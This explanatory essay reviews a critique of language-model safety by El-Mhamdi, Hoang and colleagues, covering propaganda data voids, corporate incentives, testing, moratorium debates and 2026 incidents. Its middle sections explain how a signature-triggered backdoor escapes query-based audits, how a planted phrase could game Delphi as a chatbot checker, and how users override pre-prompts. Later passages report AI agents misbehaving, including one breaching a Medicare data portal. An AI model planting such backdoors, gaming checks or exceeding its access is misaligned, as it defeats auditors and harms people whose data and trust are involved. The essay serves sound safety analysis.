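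A company can block a website from search much faster than it can retrain a model, but blocking may achieve little. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. Both models repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of answers, sometimes with a warning or a rebuttal. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on those sites in search fell from 30 out of 34 to one. The number that agreed with the claim hardly changed, with 10 in one condition and 13 in the other.

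Propaganda also appears on mainstream sites. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) used trained coders to check whether 2,183 search results in nine languages supported Russian propaganda narratives. A blocklist missed most of the pages that did, because many were on mainstream sites.

### Whether the models are "stochastic parrots"

El-Mhamdi and colleagues call language models "stochastic parrots" that repeat and amplify their training data. They borrowed the phrase from a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors, who used it for systems that string words together by probability, without reference to meaning.

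The label no longer accurately describes what models can do. In 2026, AI models proved open mathematical conjectures, which they couldn't have done by repeating their training text, because it didn't contain the proofs.

The argument about disinformation doesn't depend on the label. Anyone with the right training, or a proof-checking program, can verify a proof without trusting whoever produced it. But nobody can work out by reasoning alone whether Russian troops have taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, one of the questions in GDI's test. A model has to rely on reports, as a person does. GDI asked Mistral eight times and got a different answer each time, ranging from a statement that there was no evidence of a takeover to an unqualified claim that Russia controlled the village.

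More capable models make the first of the two claims more serious but weaken the second. Propagandists can use them to write better propaganda, but the models can also assess what they read instead of repeating it. In the tests by Tonneau and colleagues, smaller models often mistook pages about a propaganda narrative for pages that endorsed it. The strongest model did better but still made many errors. In GDI's test, Claude flagged or contradicted 60 percent of the claims it repeated and presented 28 percent as true. Mistral flagged or contradicted 20 percent of the claims it repeated.

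## Company incentives, safety claims and the call for a moratorium

AI companies test their models, train them to refuse harmful requests and publish reports on the results, but Hoang and his co-authors don't think this is enough. They argue that companies earn more by releasing models quickly, and that they fund many of the researchers who might contradict them. They also argue that none of the usual safeguards is guaranteed to work. A company's motives don't determine whether its product is safe, so they matter mainly for deciding how much proof to ask for.

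### Money, secrecy and the comparison with tobacco

Hoang was making the argument about money before ChatGPT, when his main targets were Facebook and Google. In *Une IA a résolu la morale (ou pas)* ("an AI has solved morality, or not"), a Science4All video script from about late 2021, he discussed the internal documents that Frances Haugen had leaked from Facebook. He said they showed that Facebook changed its news feed in 2018 and that many employees saw the change spreading sensational and divisive posts. The change also made Facebook more addictive, he said, which pleased its shareholders.

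Those documents came from inside the company, so they are good evidence of the conflict Hoang describes, but they concern a news feed. For language models, El-Mhamdi and colleagues rely mostly on press reports. They cite a 2023 Bloomberg article in which Google employees blamed the AI race for ethical lapses, and a TechCrunch article about Microsoft laying off an ethical AI team. A company can close one such team and keep others, so the layoffs prove little by themselves. Secrecy matters more, because outsiders can't check a company's claims about a model or its data without examining them. On this point the paper cites two researchers who complained in The Guardian in 2021 that Facebook was obstructing their work on disinformation.

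The paper's harshest criticism is of research funding. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe conflicts of interest as "alarmingly huge" in AI and even worse in AI ethics, citing a 2021 article that compares the technology industry's influence on universities with that of tobacco companies. They also cite a 2020 Reuters report that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in research papers. This reminds them of campaigns in which the tobacco, sugar and oil industries praised and funded scholars who spoke well of dangerous products, while disparaging those who called for regulation.

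The footnote about Google's approval system is attached to the words "strike a positive tone", so the authors evidently saw the delay to their own paper as another example. They don't say that Google asked for changes, and they could not have told a deliberate delay from a slow routine review. But one author's second affiliation gave Google some control over when a paper criticizing its products appeared, which is a conflict of interest even if nobody intended to censor anything.

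The tobacco comparison is also weaker because tobacco companies spent decades denying that their product was dangerous, while some AI executives say openly that theirs could be. *ChatGPT must be regulated and A.I. 'can be used by bad actors'* (Mollman, 2023) reports such a warning from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French company Mistral, has instead asked for light regulation in Europe. Fortune (2024) suggested that this might partly explain why he dismisses the more worrying predictions about AI.

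Self-interest could explain both positions, since strict rules often burden small companies more than large ones. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that large companies could use demands for differential privacy to shut out competitors with fewer staff. Because the same motive could lie behind opposite claims, it doesn't show which is true, and outsiders still have to check them.

Claims about differential privacy are unusually easy to check because the guarantee includes a number, ε. According to research the paper cites, Apple's iOS 10 used an ε of 14, which allows one person's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of about 1.2 million. Apple can truthfully say it uses differential privacy, but the guarantee is close to worthless. Other companies leave out the number, protect only some of the data, or use the label to justify collecting more sensitive information. El-Mhamdi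 and colleagues call this "ethics washing". Google did better with VaultGemma, publishing both ε and the length of text the guarantee protects.

### The "alchemical fixes"

The most common safeguard is testing, in which reviewers send a model many prompts and look for bad answers, often after its release. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of possible prompts, even with automated tools. About 15 percent of the searches Google receives each day are new. Testers also miss near variants, just as TikTok removed the hashtag #StoptheSteal but left #StoptheStealing.

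This is correct, but a tester can learn something without trying everything. If an auditor draws 3,000 real queries at random and finds no failures, the failure rate for queries of that kind is very probably below one in a thousand. The objection is much stronger when applied to attackers, who look for prompts that cause failures, because an auditor learns little about those prompts from a random sample of ordinary queries.

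When testers or journalists find a fault, the company can patch it. Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", and translation software used to fill in a gender by stereotype. Developers fixed this in 2018 after press coverage, but in 2021 the same problem appeared in translations from Hungarian. Patches cover the cases someone has noticed, and developers may have to repeat the work for every new model.

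Fine-tuning on more reliable examples changes the model itself, and El-Mhamdi and colleagues concede that it seems to reduce harm. But they say it offers no guarantee, because a model that behaves well in most situations may still produce disinformation when someone phrases a request unexpectedly. Later poisoning experiments by Graf and colleagues are consistent with this, as ordinary fine-tuning weakened the bias they had planted but did not remove it.

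In a pre-prompt, the company describes a well-behaved AI in plain language and tells the model to act like it. The model receives these instructions and the user's message as the same kind of text, so a user can try to write a message that overrides them. In 2023, very simple attempts sometimes worked. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also warned that a long conversation could push the pre-prompt out of the text the model can take into account. This is less of a problem now that models handle far longer texts, but there is still no proof that a model will always prioritize the company's instructions over the user's.

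El-Mhamdi and colleagues are most hopeful about teaching a model what people want, usually by having people vote on possible answers. A model trained this way might learn to recognize sensitive passages and remove them from training data. These could include secrets that other people have written about, which differential privacy misses. The researchers say that the method lacks a good theory and, above all, a large and secure database of reliable human judgments. Tournesol is meant to supply that database.

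Hoang's video script about Delphi, a program that the Allen Institute for AI trained to give moral verdicts, shows why he cares so much about where the judgments come from. He found that Delphi would approve of almost anything if the user added "if you really want to". He then imagined a regulator using Delphi to check chatbots. A company could feed Delphi examples that taught it to approve of any sentence containing a certain phrase, then have its own chatbot add the phrase to every answer, so that the chatbot passed the check without behaving any better.

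### Backdoors that testing cannot find

In 2022 the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and three colleagues proved that a developer who controls the whole training process can plant a backdoor that nobody can find by querying the model. Such a developer doesn't need to poison anyone's data. The proof uses digital signatures, which are strings of numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message but that anyone with the matching public key can check.

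Suppose a company builds a program that decides which posts to remove, and the developer makes it check small details of each post for a valid signature. The program behaves normally unless it finds one, in which case it gives whatever verdict the developer has chosen. Anyone with the secret key can then alter a post slightly so that it carries a signature and isn't removed.

An auditor would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If one random input in 2¹²⁸ carried a valid signature, an auditor trying a billion inputs a second would need about 10²² years on average to find one. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that nobody has a fast way to forge signatures.

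El-Mhamdi and colleagues worry that an authoritarian government could get a large company to plant such a backdoor. The theorem shows only that this is possible, and they cite no case of it. An auditor who can read the program might notice the added step. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to hide a backdoor even from such an auditor, but only in narrower kinds of models. El-Mhamdi and colleagues want many parties to build models together in a way that each can verify, to avoid trusting a single developer.

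### The three demands

El-Mhamdi and colleagues first call on regulators to adopt a presumption of non-compliance. A large AI model would count as unlawful until its developer showed that it obeyed the law, including European data protection rules and laws against discrimination. Independent, well-funded agencies would certify models before companies could sell them. At present, critics usually have to prove a violation, although the company holds most of the evidence. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that makers of aircraft, medicines, food and cars already have to show that their products are safe.

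The comparison supports moving the burden of proof, but it weakens their criticism of testing. Regulators approve medicines after trials on a sample of patients, and they approve aircraft without mathematical proof that the aircraft will not crash. If that standard is good enough, tests of a language model also count as evidence. If the authors insist on mathematical guarantees, they are asking more of AI than of the industries they hold up as examples. They could reply that attackers search for a model's weak points, while nobody searches for the one patient on whom a pill will fail. That is a good reason for harder tests, but it doesn't make proof the only acceptable evidence.

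The theorem about backdoors also implies that an agency could not certify that a model had no backdoor just by querying the finished model. Inspectors would need access to the training process as well.

Second, they demand that scientists and journalists be more rigorous, especially about positive claims of safety and privacy, and look at who pays the people making them. They want scientists to favour security research when reviewing papers, hiring colleagues and awarding grants, which would benefit the authors' own field. They also want calls for bans to become normal in scientific papers, as they are in tobacco research. The emphasis on positive claims is too narrow for journalists, since alarming figures need the same care.

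El-Mhamdi and colleagues call for a moratorium under which developers would stop selling large AI models or deploying them widely, in government as well as in business. It would also cover any other very large model trained mostly on varied material from users, including the recommendation systems of YouTube and TikTok. They give no end date. A model could presumably return to the market once an agency had certified it. But if the agency required the strong guarantees that the paper's theorems rule out for accurate models, the moratorium on those models would never end.

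### The pause letter and extinction risk

On 29 March 2023, hundreds of people, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute. According to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, they asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and described an "out-of-control race" to build them.

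The letter asked for almost the reverse of the moratorium in Hoang's paper. It would have allowed a company to keep selling ChatGPT to everyone, while the moratorium would have allowed the company to train a stronger model in private. The signatories worried about future systems that nobody could understand or control, while El-Mhamdi and colleagues worried about insecure products already in use. Their May 2023 revision lists threats to justice, public health and security, and does not mention the letter or human extinction. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* describes a similar approach in court, where a Hawaii resident sought an order to stop OpenAI from deploying its products in the state.

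Hoang had written about existential risk before, mostly in connection with YouTube. In *Pathways*, a 2021 forum post about Google's plans for a general-purpose AI system, he asked readers for probability estimates and gave his own. He put the chance of human-level AI by 2025 at 40 percent. He was 99 percent sure that a recommendation algorithm could become an artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 95 percent sure that YouTube's would be an existential threat if it did. One commenter replied that predicting what people will watch does not reward planning in the physical world. So far the commenter looks right, since the most general AI systems were developed from language models.

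In comments on the same forum, Hoang linked his concern about extinction to algorithms that companies had already deployed. He wrote that YouTube's algorithm recommends addictive videos, some of which make viewers angrier and more radical, and that this may increase international tension and with it the risk of nuclear war. He conceded that the added risk might not be dramatic, but thought it was already present.

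Critics of the letter raised objections that apply only partly to Hoang's proposal. In *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, Spinellis complained that a pause would hold back OpenAI while its competitors caught up, but a moratorium on deployment would stop every seller at once. Globernance's *Moratoire artificiel* (2023) suggested that six months might be both too long and too short, and that a pause might be unworkable. *La faisabilité d'une pause*, by the French campaign group Pause IA, replies that societies often limit technologies, and cites polls in which nearly 70 percent of the public support a pause.

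Public support does not make a moratorium enforceable. Regulators can see a product on sale more easily than a training run, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Competition between countries is another obstacle. El-Mhamdi and colleagues responded to this concern in 2023 by writing that the Chinese government seemed to put control of these systems ahead of rapid release. Chinese companies have since released many powerful models for anyone to download, which makes that response less convincing.

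### Degrees of safety and the evidence of 2026

Safeguards that come without guarantees can still differ greatly. Euronews' *Mistral AI models 60 times more prone to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025) reports an outside comparison of Mistral's models with OpenAI's. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy on child safety and would study the findings. Neither company could prove its models safe, but a difference that large matters to anyone choosing between them and to regulators deciding what to allow.

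Companies can also combine safeguards. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten, independently of one another, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. But attackers can look for a method that defeats all three, so the real figure may be much worse. Even a failure rate of one in a million means a thousand failures a day for a system that handles a billion requests daily.

A moratorium would also stop useful products, and Hoang does not deny that AI has uses. In 2021 he co-wrote an article describing recommendation algorithms as a neglected opportunity for public health, and in his script about Delphi he says that doing without AI is no longer an option. These statements are more consistent with certification than with a general halt, because an agency could approve some uses and refuse others.

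By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). The cases confirm that safeguards fail in practice, but nobody can calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. OpenAI's decision to publish them is also evidence against a simple account of corporate secrecy, though disclosure can be slow. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September.

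In November 2026 METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's research was accelerating. The error made the situation look less urgent, which is consistent with the argument about incentives, though one error doesn't establish a pattern. METR also had access to internal data for a separate assessment that month, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the parts they can't see. A moratorium on sales might not affect the acceleration of Anthropic's research at all, because much of it comes from AI the company uses in that research.

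Illinois has adopted part of what the paper recommended to regulators. A law signed in July 2026 is the first in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that build the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits, which begin in 2028, will give outsiders a regular role in checking companies' claims, but a yearly audit of a developer does not certify each model before its release.
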